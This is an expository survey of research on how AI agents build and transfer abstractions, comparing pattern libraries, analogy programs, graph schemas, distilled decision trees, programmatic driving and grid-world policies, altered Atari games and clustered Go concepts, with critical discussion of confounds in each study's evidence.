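The library starts empty. After every five maps, or every ten cubes, the program prompts a vision-language model with excerpts from stored scenes to propose patterns that might recur. The model may propose up to ten patterns at a time in the grid worlds and up to three for the cube. The program removes duplicates and adds the rest to the library.

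Some of the proposals are wrong, so the program tests them on the stored scenes. It hides some of the facts, uses the patterns to predict the hidden values, and chooses the weights that make the true values most probable by maximizing the sum of $\log p$ over all hidden facts. If the cell in the example had turned out to be safe, the third pattern would tend to get a higher weight. This step doesn't change the patterns the model wrote.

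The stored scenes include both observed values and values that patterns filled in earlier. A wrong guess that the program never checked can therefore later count as evidence for the pattern that produced it.

The standard version of FrozenLake places holes at random, so their arrangement has no pattern to learn. Jian and colleagues designed six tiles of 4 by 4 cells and built every map from them. They told the model that the maps consist of such tiles and that it must not consider tiles in shifted positions. The FrozenLake result therefore shows that the system can recover regularities that people put there when it is given their shape. Crafter is a fairer test of what the system can discover for itself because its terrain has its own regularities, although there the model was told to use its background knowledge of Minecraft.

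### What the patterns saved

The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. A plan counts as successful if it achieves the goal. Tokens are the units of text and image data that users of such models pay for.

| World | Successful plans, whole picture at once | Piece by piece, no patterns | Piece by piece, with patterns | Tokens per task, no patterns | Tokens per task, with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
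| FrozenLake | 85% | 100% | 91% | 5,700 | 3,400 |
| Crafter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 230,600 | 146,300 |
| CubeBench | 0% | 100% | 100% | 5,000 | 4,700 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from looking at the picture piece by piece under the planner's guidance. When GPT-5.4 chose its own crops instead, its success rose to 96% on the cube but stayed at zero in Crafter, so this was not a reliable substitute. The patterns reduced the cost by 41% in FrozenLake, 37% in Crafter and 6% on the cube. The saving on the cube is small partly because the patterns can replace at most 8 of the 54 looks, one for each corner.

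In FrozenLake, the saving came with a failure in about one plan out of eleven. Jian and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, but whether it is depends on how serious a failure is, just as the broad door pattern was worth having only if alarms took little of the robot's time. In Crafter, where the patterns changed only the order of the looks, every plan still succeeded.

The savings depended on the weights. When all patterns counted equally, the program saved no looks in FrozenLake or on the cube, and proposing patterns made the whole process slightly less efficient than using no library. In Crafter, the saving fell from 37% to 19%.

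In FrozenLake, the patterns reduced the number of looks per map from about 56 to 32. A gate that required all 15 other cells of a tile to be known could hardly save that many looks, so the implemented version presumably accepts partial matches. This would also explain why equal weights saved no looks, since many tiles fit when only a few of their cells are known.

Jian and colleagues also ran a small test of transfer, using the patterns and weights learned on 64 by 64 Crafter maps unchanged on 128 by 128 maps. The average number of looks fell by a third, from about 2,350 to 1,570, close to the saving on the original maps. This result is encouraging but not surprising, because a cross of five cells means the same thing on a map of any size. The larger maps contained more terrain of the same kind, so the test doesn't show how well the patterns would work on terrain that follows other rules.

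### Matching by shared relations

A library of this kind matches a situation only if the same named things occur in it. People often see that two situations are alike even when different things play the same roles. *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, by Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, introduced SME, a program that looks for this kind of likeness and implements the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy.

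Suppose the robot's memory contains *closed(door)*, *fits(key, door)* and *holding(robot, key)*, and a statement that the last two facts cause *can-open(robot, door)*. The robot then comes to a barrier it has never seen, described by *closed(barrier)*, *fits(badge, barrier)* and *holding(robot, badge)*. SME pairs statements that have the same relation, but each object can be paired with only one other, and if two statements are paired, the objects in them must be paired too. SME therefore pairs the door with the barrier and the key with the badge.

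Often several pairings are possible. SME ranks pairings higher when they match connected systems of relations, especially systems that include relations between relations, such as "cause". It then adds to the new description whatever the old one contains and the new one lacks. In the example, the result is *can-open(robot, barrier)*.

Gentner and Forbus (2025) call such conclusions "candidate inferences" because nothing guarantees that they are true. If the barrier had an alarm, the fact *alarmed(barrier)* would have no partner in the old description, and the robot would still reach the same conclusion. *Extending SME to handle large-scale cognitive modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version that evaluates the inferences and lets the task impose constraints on the mapping. A designer could use such a constraint to stop a door without an alarm from matching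 a barrier with one, but would have to know that alarms matter.

Aligning two descriptions can also produce a new pattern from the relations they share. Hancock and Forbus (2024), in *Qualitative Event Perception*, use this method in a program that plays the strategy game Freeciv and learns to defend its cities. After each battle for a city, the program writes a description of who took part, how many units each side had and how those numbers changed. It stores descriptions of won and lost battles in separate pools.

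Comparing a new battle with every stored one in detail would be slow, so a quick first stage compares only how often each relation and attribute occurs. It passes at most three candidates to SME, which compares them in detail. If the best match is close enough, the program merges the two descriptions; otherwise, it stores the new battle separately. When merging, it replaces particular cities and units with placeholders, drops facts that occur too rarely, and records the minimum, maximum and mean of each number.

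To choose an action, the program describes a city as if a battle were about to start and retrieves the most similar stored description. Suppose that description covers three lost battles, with one, zero and one defenders, and the city now has one defender. Because the city has no more defenders than the highest number in those defeats, the program looks for a way to strengthen it, such as building another unit. The researchers supplied the goal of increasing the number of defenders by hand, so the program didn't learn it. The rule is cautious, since a single defeat with six defenders is enough for the program to treat six as too few in similar cities.

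The program first has to decide where one episode ends and the next begins. Suppose three enemy units attack a city one after another, and the city defeats two of them but falls to the third. If the program considers only the map squares of the attacker and the city, it records three battles against a single attacker, two of which the city won. If it considers the whole area the units can reach, it records one lost battle against three attackers. In the experiment, the wider view produced fewer episodes (117 instead of 164) with more facts in each (77 instead of 65 on average). Over ten games, the program with the wider view kept more cities and more gold, despite having fewer examples.

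SME checks whether descriptions correspond, but not whether actions have corresponding effects. *Analogy making as amortised model construction* (Nagy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining an analogy as two mappings, one from old states to new ones and one from old actions to new ones. Rewards and transitions, which include the effects of actions, must correspond under both mappings. In the paper's example, a child learns that a password is the "key" to an email account. The locked door corresponds to the logged-out account, and getting the key corresponds to recalling the password. If the correspondence is exact, an optimal policy for the old task is also optimal for the new one.

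Analogies are usually partial, so Nagy and colleagues require the correspondence only for relevant states and actions. A password can correspond to a key, for example, even though nobody turns it in a lock. They imagine a library of reusable fragments, such as "door" and "chair", from which a person assembles a model of a new situation. This can fail for a chair on a pedestal in a museum. It matches the fragment "chair", and a person could physically sit on it, but the result would not be what earlier chairs would lead them to expect. The pedestal is relevant, but nothing in the fragment indicates that. The paper presents a framework without experiments and leaves open how a system would determine what is relevant.

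### Keeping the layout and relearning the appearance

The door pattern keeps the identities of objects and discards their positions. The program in *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the layout of a room and discards what each place looks like.

An agent walks through a room while the program records its actions and observations. Many places look the same, so the program allows several hidden states for each appearance and uses the preceding steps to infer which one the agent is in. It learns two tables. The first gives the probability that each action leads from one hidden state to another, and the second links each hidden state to what the agent sees there. A *graph schema* is the first table without the second.

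In a new room, the program keeps each stored layout fixed and fits a new table of appearances to it as the agent walks around. A layout of the wrong shape fits badly because the agent sees a wall where the layout predicts open floor. The program chooses the layout that makes the observations most probable. The agent can then plan routes, even through parts of the room it hasn't visited.

Guntupalli and colleagues tested this in six simulated three-dimensional rooms with new colours and lighting. The program found the right layout in every room within 2,000 steps, and usually within 1,000. Learning a room from scratch took about 50,000. In two-dimensional rooms, the program learned five layouts at medium size and then recognized all of them in three sizes. This took at most 95 steps if the schema also recorded which places look alike, and at most 255 if it didn't. For a larger space composed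 of four known rooms, the program learned a perfect model in under 10,000 steps, while a program without schemas was still much worse after 30,000.

The researchers also compared the schema method with a neural network on a game in which the agent finds symbols on a 4-by-4 grid and the symbols change places every round. The schema method learned the grid in 900 steps, while the network needed more than a billion. Both then took the shortest routes to their goals. The comparison somewhat favours the schema method because the researchers wrote its exploration rule by hand.

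In the recognition tests, the agent's store always contained the right layout. When the researchers gave the agent a schema that differed from the room in size and obstacle position, its performance declined gradually as the difference grew. This gradual decline depended on an adjustment that allows for the possibility that an action leaves the hidden state unchanged, so that a short corridor in the schema can represent a longer one. Without the adjustment, the agent never reached its goal in the larger rooms.

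If the doors in building A were repainted, the pattern "closed grey door" would no longer match, but a schema of the building would still work. The schema would be of little use in building B because the floor plan is different. It is also only partly readable. A person can draw the graph and may recognize the shape of a room, but the hidden states have no names.

### Converting a neural policy into a tree

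The methods so far build their patterns from descriptions of scenes. *Distillation* instead starts from a neural network that already performs well and trains a simpler model to imitate it. The simpler model is often a decision tree, which compares one feature at a time with a threshold and follows the "yes" or "no" branch until it reaches an action. Unlike a library of patterns, a tree prescribes an action in every situation, so its output doesn't show when a situation is unfamiliar.

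Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured how much performance is lost in the conversion. They distilled networks into trees with at most five or eight levels of questions, and also developed SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly. The table gives average rewards over 25 test episodes. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

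| Task | Neural network | Distilled tree, 5 levels | Distilled tree, 8 levels | SYMPOL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole) | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Mountain car (drive up a hill) | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Lunar lander (land a spacecraft) | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| Pendulum (swing up and hold) | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| DoorKey (fetch key, open door) | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
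| LavaGap (cross lava by a gap) | 0.760 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.953 |

The distilled trees nearly matched the network in DoorKey, but they failed to land the spacecraft and did far worse than the network on the pendulum. Marton and colleagues attribute the good results in grid worlds such as DoorKey to simple rules and a lack of randomness. Grid worlds also consist of distinct objects, which suit a tree's yes-or-no questions better than continuous angles and speeds do. A successful conversion in DoorKey is therefore weak evidence that conversion will work for a robot arm.

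Allowing more questions reduced the loss but made the trees harder to read. On the control tasks, which exclude the two grid worlds, the trees with five levels had 60 nodes on average and those with eight had 292. The SYMPOL trees averaged about 50 nodes after the program removed redundant branches.

Training a tree directly is difficult because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the tree's choices, so the usual training method can't tell which way to adjust it. SYMPOL rounds each choice to yes or no when the tree acts, but ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustments. People then read the same tree that the program trained, so nothing is lost in a conversion. SYMPOL still did worse than a network on the lunar lander, scoring −57 against the network's 241. That difference must come from the tree's limited form or from the difficulty of training it.

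An exact, readable tree can also encode a policy that doesn't transfer. In a small grid world called DistShift, an agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal, which stayed in the same corner throughout training. SYMPOL solved the task with a tree that made the agent follow the wall, by keeping an empty cell on its left, and avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with unreadable policies. The fault was easy to find in the tree, which had no rule for approaching the goal. After the researchers retrained the agent with the objects in random positions, it reached the goal.

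### When the same event looks different

Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, build libraries of patterns for simulated physics. A simulation produces a trace, which lists the position of every object at every moment and is too long and numerical for a language model to use well. The library translates the trace into named events, such as "bounce" or "ball pocketed". Each pattern is a short program that detects one kind of event in the trace. People or a language model supply the names, a language model writes candidate programs, and a search procedure repeatedly varies the ones with the best scores.

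These libraries are useful even with only 12 patterns each. Qwen-3.6 27B, the largest dense language model in the main tests, succeeded at a billiards task 86% of the time when it received named events from its earlier attempts, compared with 49% when it received images of them. The same change raised its success rate from 45% to 56% in one set of physics puzzles and from 13% to 22% in another. Performance generally improved as the libraries grew, although in the hardest puzzles it levelled off at about ten patterns.

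The search scores candidate programs in a way that works against recognizing the same event in a different place. A program scores well if it gives similar reports for similar traces and different reports for different ones, where the difference between two traces is the average distance between corresponding objects. If two balls collide, and the same collision then happens half a metre to the right, every object is half a metre from its counterpart. The traces therefore count as different, and a program scores better if its reports on them differ too, even though the physics is the same.

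Memery and Subr acknowledge that learning may treat the same event at another position or angle as a distinct one, so that a library needs several versions of one pattern. Programs can partly compensate by using speeds and directions of contact instead of positions. The bounce detector in their paper, for example, reports a bounce when an object's vertical motion changes from downward to upward, anywhere in the scene. But it ignores horizontal motion, so it would miss a ball that rebounds sideways from a wall. Most readers would also call that a bounce, and they couldn't tell from the pattern's name that it is excluded.

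Other candidate programs had fixed thresholds that made them report almost the same thing all the time. In one set of puzzles, the simulator records moments at uneven intervals, and some programs wrongly treated a long interval as a high speed. Some programs with such faults still scored well.

The method worked in all three environments, but Memery and Subr learned a separate library for each and didn't transfer patterns between them. Both puzzle libraries with human labels include a pattern called "bounce", but the two are different programs, each learned from its own simulator's traces.

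## Does the symbolic form cause the transfer?

Researchers have often claimed that readable policies transfer better than neural networks. The wall-following tree in DistShift was readable but failed when the goal moved, though a single failure doesn't show which kind of policy transfers better overall. Much of the evidence for the claim comes from a racing game.

### Short programs on unseen race tracks

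In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained agents to drive a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. Each agent received readings from 29 sensors and controlled the accelerator and steering. Some agents were neural networks. The others were short programs, found by searching for programs that imitated a trained network.

The programs had to fit a template, which the researchers called a sketch. It allowed a few nested "if" conditions, each leading to a PID controller, a standard engineering device that pushes a measured quantity towards a target. In one accelerator program that the search found, there is only one condition. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the target for the engine speed is 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise the target is 0.40. The program then sets the accelerator to

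$$a = 3.97\,e_t + 0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4} e_{t-i} + 48.79\,(h_{t-1} - h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the latest engine speed and $e_t$ is the target minus $h_t$. The first term gives more power the further the engine is below its target, the second responds to a shortfall that persists over the last five readings, and the third eases off while the engine is speeding up. Suppose the last five readings were all 0.40. If the car is on the centre line, the program sets the accelerator to about 0.16. If the car has drifted off the line, it sets the accelerator to 0. The program uses 2 of the 29 sensors and ignores the rest.

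Much of the driving knowledge came from the sketch. Without it, twelve hours of search found no program that could finish a race. The "if" conditions contributed little. On the easier of two training tracks, programs took 61.60 seconds per lap without conditions and 61.56 with them. On the harder track, programs without conditions were about six seconds slower.

The networks were faster than the programs on the training tracks. They lapped the easier track in 54 seconds and the harder one in 1:50, while the programs took 1:02 and 2:39. On four tracks that neither had seen, the programs finished every race, while the networks always crashed after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The programs also steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors that the programs depend on failed half the time, a program trained on the easier track drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while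 the network drove 21 metres.

Verma and colleagues concluded that programs transfer more easily, provided the sketch is well designed. They treated the programs as readable by construction and didn't test whether people could read them.

However, the programs differed from the networks in more than their symbolic form. They also used far fewer inputs and drove more slowly. Any of these three differences could have kept the car on an unfamiliar track. Driving slowly, for example, reduces how much a program needs to know about each bend.

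### Programs that crash too

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, compared programs and networks again, this time with 25 training runs for each of five tracks. Programs from the 2018 method crashed on their own training tracks exactly as often as the networks they imitated, in 24% of runs on the easiest track and 92% on the hardest. The new method, PROPEL, alternates between improving a policy with a neural network and converting the result back into a program. Its programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs.

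The researchers then tested the PROPEL programs and the networks from each track on the other four, which gives 20 combinations. The programs finished at least half of their runs in 10 combinations, and the networks did so in 2. In those 2, the network was faster than the program, with lap times of 92 seconds against 102 and 91 against 201.

The programs may have transferred partly because they drove slowly. Those trained on the twisting Aalborg track took 201 seconds to lap the easy G-Track, more than twice the 94 seconds taken by programs trained on G-Track itself.

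PROPEL started from a simple controller that the researchers had written by hand, which finished all five tracks without crashing, at four to seven minutes per lap. This controller had learned nothing on any track, so there was nothing to transfer. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, the resulting agents failed on several tracks, even though PROPEL had also converted them into programs.

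### Rewarding the network for caution

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested the speed explanation directly. They left the network's form and its 29 sensors alone and changed only the reward:

$$r = \beta\, V_x\cos\theta - |V_x\sin\theta| - V_x\,|d|$$

Here $V_x$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalize driving across it and away from the centre. The earlier experiments used $\beta = 1$. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with $\beta = 0.5$, which halves the reward for progress and leaves the penalties unchanged.

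For a car in the middle of the track, $r$ is the speed multiplied by $\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta|$. With $\beta = 1$, going faster increases $r$ as long as the car points less than 45 degrees away from the direction of the track. With $\beta = 0.5$, the limit is about 27 degrees. Training with the lower value therefore gives a network a stronger incentive to slow the car when it isn't well aligned with the track.

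The table shows average lap times in minutes and seconds. The programs and the networks with the original reward are those from 2018.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:41 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
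| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:17 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Only networks that had learned their training track were tested on new ones, and most of those finished. A network can therefore transfer in this game without becoming a program or giving up any inputs. However, most of the cautious networks never learned their training track. Of the 30 that trained on G-Track-1, only 10 could also drive G-Track-2.

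The result shows that caution can be enough for transfer, but it is less clear whether caution is also why the *programs* transferred. On G-Track-1, the programs were only about seven seconds slower than the original networks, compared with 23 seconds for the cautious networks, and the programs still finished the new tracks. Something else, such as smoother steering or fewer inputs, may have helped them there. On Aalborg and the two tracks that go with it, the cautious networks were faster than the programs and still didn't crash. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would also stop transferring if the search found ones that drove the training track faster, but they didn't test this.

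### Giving the network the program's inputs

The second set of experiments uses Karel, a robot that moves through a grid and can pick up and put down markers. LEAPS, a system that Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2021, writes programs for it. These programs can check only a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the cell in front is clear or whether the robot's own cell contains a marker. LEAPS learned the programs on 8-by-8 or 12-by-12 grids, and they were then tested on 100-by-100 grids.

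In the original comparison, one network took the whole grid as input and did well on some small grids, but failed completely on the large ones. A 100 by 100 map looks nothing like an 8 by 8 map, but the yes-or-no tests give much the same answers on a grid of any size. In the terms of Vereecken and colleagues, the program's description of the world had a much larger transfer cover than the network's before either had learned anything.

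Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local tests as the programs and the robot's last action. The last action distinguishes situations that look the same locally, such as going up and going down a staircase. The table gives the average score on small grids and then on large ones. A score of 1.00 means the agent solved the task completely.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, local tests and long memory | Network, local tests and last action |
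|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network transferred perfectly in four of the five tasks, and in two of those it did far better than the programs. In the maze, for example, an agent that sees only its surroundings can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

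No method transferred in Harvester, where the robot has to collect markers spread over the grid. The network given the whole grid did best on small Harvester grids, so the local tests may leave out something the task needs. If so, the coarse description applies everywhere in Harvester but no longer supports a good policy.

Reducing the inputs was not enough by itself. The network in the fourth column also received only local tests, but it had a more complex, harder-to-train form of memory (an LSTM) and often failed even on the small grids. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Rajabpour and colleagues tuned the training settings of their own network but took the other results from the 2021 paper. Still, the small network is no more readable than the large one, so the readability of the rule can't explain why it transferred. People chose the local tests, and that choice accounts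 for much of the transfer that might otherwise be credited to the form of the rule.

Research on classical planning, where programs solve puzzles described as objects and relations, supports the same conclusion. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) examines when neural networks can learn policies that work for every puzzle of a given type, as policies found by symbolic search can. The networks receive the relations between objects as input. They choose among possible next states instead of actions, because an action such as "pick up block 7" means nothing in a puzzle without a block 7. The paper attributes the remaining failures mainly to two causes other than deep learning itself. One is that this type of network can't represent certain distinctions between relational structures. The other is that in some types of puzzle no general policy is also optimal, so a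 system that trains for the shortest solutions may lose generality. The race-track results were similar, in that the fastest drivers crashed elsewhere.

### Where a program may still have an advantage

In a third test, a car has to leave a parking space between two other cars. The gap was 12.0 to 13.5 units long in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. The programs here are state machines, a form that Inala and colleagues proposed in 2020. Each state stands for one manoeuvre, such as "forward and left". The car switches to the next manoeuvre when it meets a simple condition, such as coming within 0.30 of the car in front.

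Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 programs and 15 networks and tried each on 100 starting positions. Six networks solved all 100 training positions, but none solved all 100 in the tighter gap. Only two programs solved all the training positions, and two solved all the positions in the tighter gap. On average, the networks' success rate fell from 86% in training to 18% in the tighter gap, and the programs' fell from 26% to 16%. The programs' rate fell much less, but mostly because it was already low in training. A driver who could choose a policy would prefer one of the two reliable programs, but a randomly chosen network would do slightly better on average than a randomly chosen program.

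Rajabpour and colleagues think the case for programs is strongest in tasks that need data structures such as stacks or queues. Both are ordered lists, but a program adds and removes items at the same end of a stack, whereas it adds them at one end of a queue and removes them from the other. In theory, networks with memory can compute anything a program can, but in practice they struggle to learn to use such lists. An agent needs a data structure like these in a maze with wide corridors and few walls, because following a wall may never lead it to the goal. To find the shortest path, it has to keep track of which cells it has already explored.

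The researchers built such a maze, with 20 by 20 cells for training and 100 by 100 for testing. Networks with memory scored 0.09 in training and 0.11 in the test. The researchers generated the program with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds, FunSearch had produced breadth-first search, which explores places from a queue, nearest first, and finds the shortest path in a maze of any size. The program scored 1.00 in both training and the test.

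This result is less decisive than it looks from the scores. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm, so the language model very probably learned it before seeing the mazes. The program could also look up every wall and the position of the goal, whereas the argument for the task assumes an agent that senses only the cells around it. If the networks had only such local readings, they worked from different inputs than the program did, which is the same flaw as in the earlier comparisons. The argument is still plausible, because a queue adds an ability that no selection of inputs can supply. For tasks of this kind, the symbolic form itself could matter.

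### Games made easier

The race tracks and large grids were at least as hard as the training tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) instead makes familiar tasks easier or changes details that shouldn't matter. It does this with HackAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a tool that alters old Atari video games while they run. The games' source code isn't available, so the tool overwrites values in the console's memory. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting ten memory cells to zero turns every car black.

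The 2025 study covers 17 games with 32 variations. Its agents trained on the original games only. Some received the screen's pixels, and others received a description of the objects on the screen. Among the latter were SCoBots, which reduce the screen to named properties and relations of objects and choose an action with a decision tree. The researchers measured the change in an agent's score as

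$$\frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of an agent that acts at random. A result of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the agent is no better than random play in the new version.

The table gives scores in the original game and then in the variation. PPO and IMPALA are widely used training methods, applied here to networks that receive pixels. The last column gives the scores of a system that is also a neural network, but its input shows only where objects are, without colours or background.

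| Game and change | People | PPO, pixels | IMPALA, pixels | Network, object positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player turned red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 256 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 290 → 4 |
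| Kangaroo, no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 4,227 → 548 |

When two colours changed in Breakout, the PPO network lost 99% of its score by the formula, while the network with object positions lost 1%. Neither network is readable, so the second network's tolerance of new colours must come from its input. That input didn't help when the game itself changed. In Freeway, with all the cars stopped, the network with object positions never got the chicken across the road.

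The decision trees lost the least. Across all the variations, the SCoBots' score relative to human experts fell by 20%, and in 9 of 15 games examined more closely they lost less than 30%. IMPALA lost more than half of its score in 10 of those 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents did worse. But the SCoBots differ from pixel-based agents in their inputs and their decision rule, and the overall figures don't separate the effects of the two. Despite its losses, IMPALA still averaged above the human experts' level in the altered games, which is a reason to compare final scores as well as changes. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing the world as objects helps but isn't enough.

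Blüml and colleagues take the failures as evidence that the agents had learned shortcuts, such as watching the opponent instead of the ball in Pong. This explanation fits the colour changes well, but some of the other cases have a simpler one. Removing the enemies from Kangaroo also removes the points for punching them, so an agent that earned its points that way has to earn them by climbing to the top of the level instead. In the earlier tests by Delfosse and colleagues, a PPO agent scored zero in this version even after training on it. The zero in the table may therefore be due more to the difficulty of finding the remaining rewards than to a shortcut.

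In the study, 128 volunteers each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. These results show that most of the changes do make the games easier for someone who understands them, but the comparison favours people in three respects. First, they always played the altered version last, when they had practised most. Second, they were beginners with plenty of room to improve, so a rise from −3 to −1 in Boxing counts as progress even though the agents fell to about the same level. Third, the researchers' example of an instruction page for players, from Freeway, includes the fact that the cars are stopped, which is information the agents did not receive.

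### Discrete concepts without names

If the content of the description matters more than whether people can read it, a system could perhaps transfer knowledge through patterns that have no human meaning. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, tried this with programs that play Go on a small 7×7 board.

Each program starts with a neural network that turns a position into 128 numbers. K-means clustering then sorts positions with similar numbers into 64 groups, which Pravetz calls concepts. A small second network learns to choose a move from the concept's number alone. The grouping is therefore a state abstraction with at most 64 classes. Using concepts did not measurably weaken a strong player, which won 99.1% of its games against the open-source program GnuGo with them and 98.5% without them.

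Pravetz trained three players separately, one with PPO, one with DQN and much less training, and one by imitating GnuGo. To transfer a policy from one player to another, an algorithm compares the centres of their groups and pairs each concept of the first player with one of the second to maximize total similarity. The second player's network then identifies the concept, and the first player's policy chooses the move, without further training.

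| Policy from | Concepts identified by | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | DQN player | 76.4% |
| PPO player | DQN player | 69.5% |
| DQN player | PPO player | 49.8% |
| Imitator | PPO player | 41.5% |
| DQN player | Imitator | 38.7% |
| PPO player | Imitator | 0% |

A player that moves at random wins 3.5% of its games, and the PPO player's policy won 9.2% when Pravetz skipped the matching and kept the concept numbers unchanged. The best two results also exceed the DQN player's 64.1% win rate with its own policy. Pravetz concludes that a strong source matters most and that the similarity of the matched concepts does not predict success.

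Other results in the same paper make it doubtful that the win rates measure strategic knowledge. When Pravetz paired each concept with its nearest counterpart and allowed repeats, all 64 were paired with the same one. The resulting policy responded the same way whatever was on the board, and won 97.2% of its games. (A point on the board can't normally be played twice, so the policy presumably worked through a fixed order of preferred moves.) The imitator likewise treated every position as the same concept and won 98%. Pravetz acknowledges that consistent play can exploit GnuGo on such a small board and calls the fixed policy degenerate. But if a policy that ignores the board wins 97% of the time, a win rate of 70% is poor evidence that an understanding of Go has transferred from one player to another.

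The same problem appears with random pairings, which won 48.4% on average but ranged from 0% to about 96%. The proper matching won 68.8% in the same comparison, but with only five pairings in the test, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Pravetz also tested whether the concepts cause the moves. Replacing the concept with each of five others in 500 positions changed the move in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. This rules out a policy that gives the same answer for nearly every concept, but it can't show much more, because the second network receives only the concept, so nothing else about the position could have influenced its choice. In another test, the player made random moves whenever a particular concept came up. How often a concept applied was a poor guide to how much depended on it. Random moves for concept 16, which covers 15.4% of positions, reduced the share of games won from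 100% to 51.8%, while for concept 47, which covers 33%, the share fell only to 90.6%.

The method failed in the Atari game Breakout, where a PPO player earned 15.1 points per life without concepts and 0.3 with them, the same as random play. According to Pravetz, the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, and the groups merge frames that look similar but require opposite moves. The groups in Go also merge positions, but the program could win that game without distinguishing them.

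The number of concepts also mattered. In a shorter experiment with PPO and DQN players, transfer worked best with 32 concepts, with 76% of games won, and failed completely with 128. Pravetz argues that coarse groups are more likely to recur in separately trained players, while fine ones depend on the details of each training run. This agrees with the theory that coarser descriptions overlap more between tasks, but the support is weak because the experiment used only 50 games per setting and an opponent that was easy to exploit.

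None of the 64 concepts has a human name. Pravetz suggests that descriptions could be added later, but this would be difficult because the clustering divided the same positions differently when it started from different random values. The average agreement between runs was 0.21, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A description of concept 16 would therefore apply to only one run of the clustering.

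## How researchers test whether people understand a stored abstraction

Nobody knows what concept 16 of the Go player means, so nobody can check by reading it whether the program uses it sensibly. A pattern such as "closed door ahead, key in hand: open it" is readable, so a guard who saw the robot open a door can trace that action back to the pattern. The owners can predict what the robot will do at a painted door before they send it to building B. If they know about the alarms, they can find the fault, a missing condition about alarms, and edit the pattern to add it.

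A person can have one of these abilities without another. For example, someone can trace every step of a long rule correctly without noticing that the rule is wrong. Most tests with people measure *simulatability*, a person's ability to work out the system's action by following its stored rules, partly because the answers are easy to mark. But the clearest demonstrations that reading a policy is useful involve finding faults in it.

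### A Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoBots, agents that play Atari games. People choose the functions that turn a SCoBot's list of objects into relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to pick actions from these values, and an algorithm distils the network into a decision tree. When researchers altered the games, these trees lost less performance than other agents.

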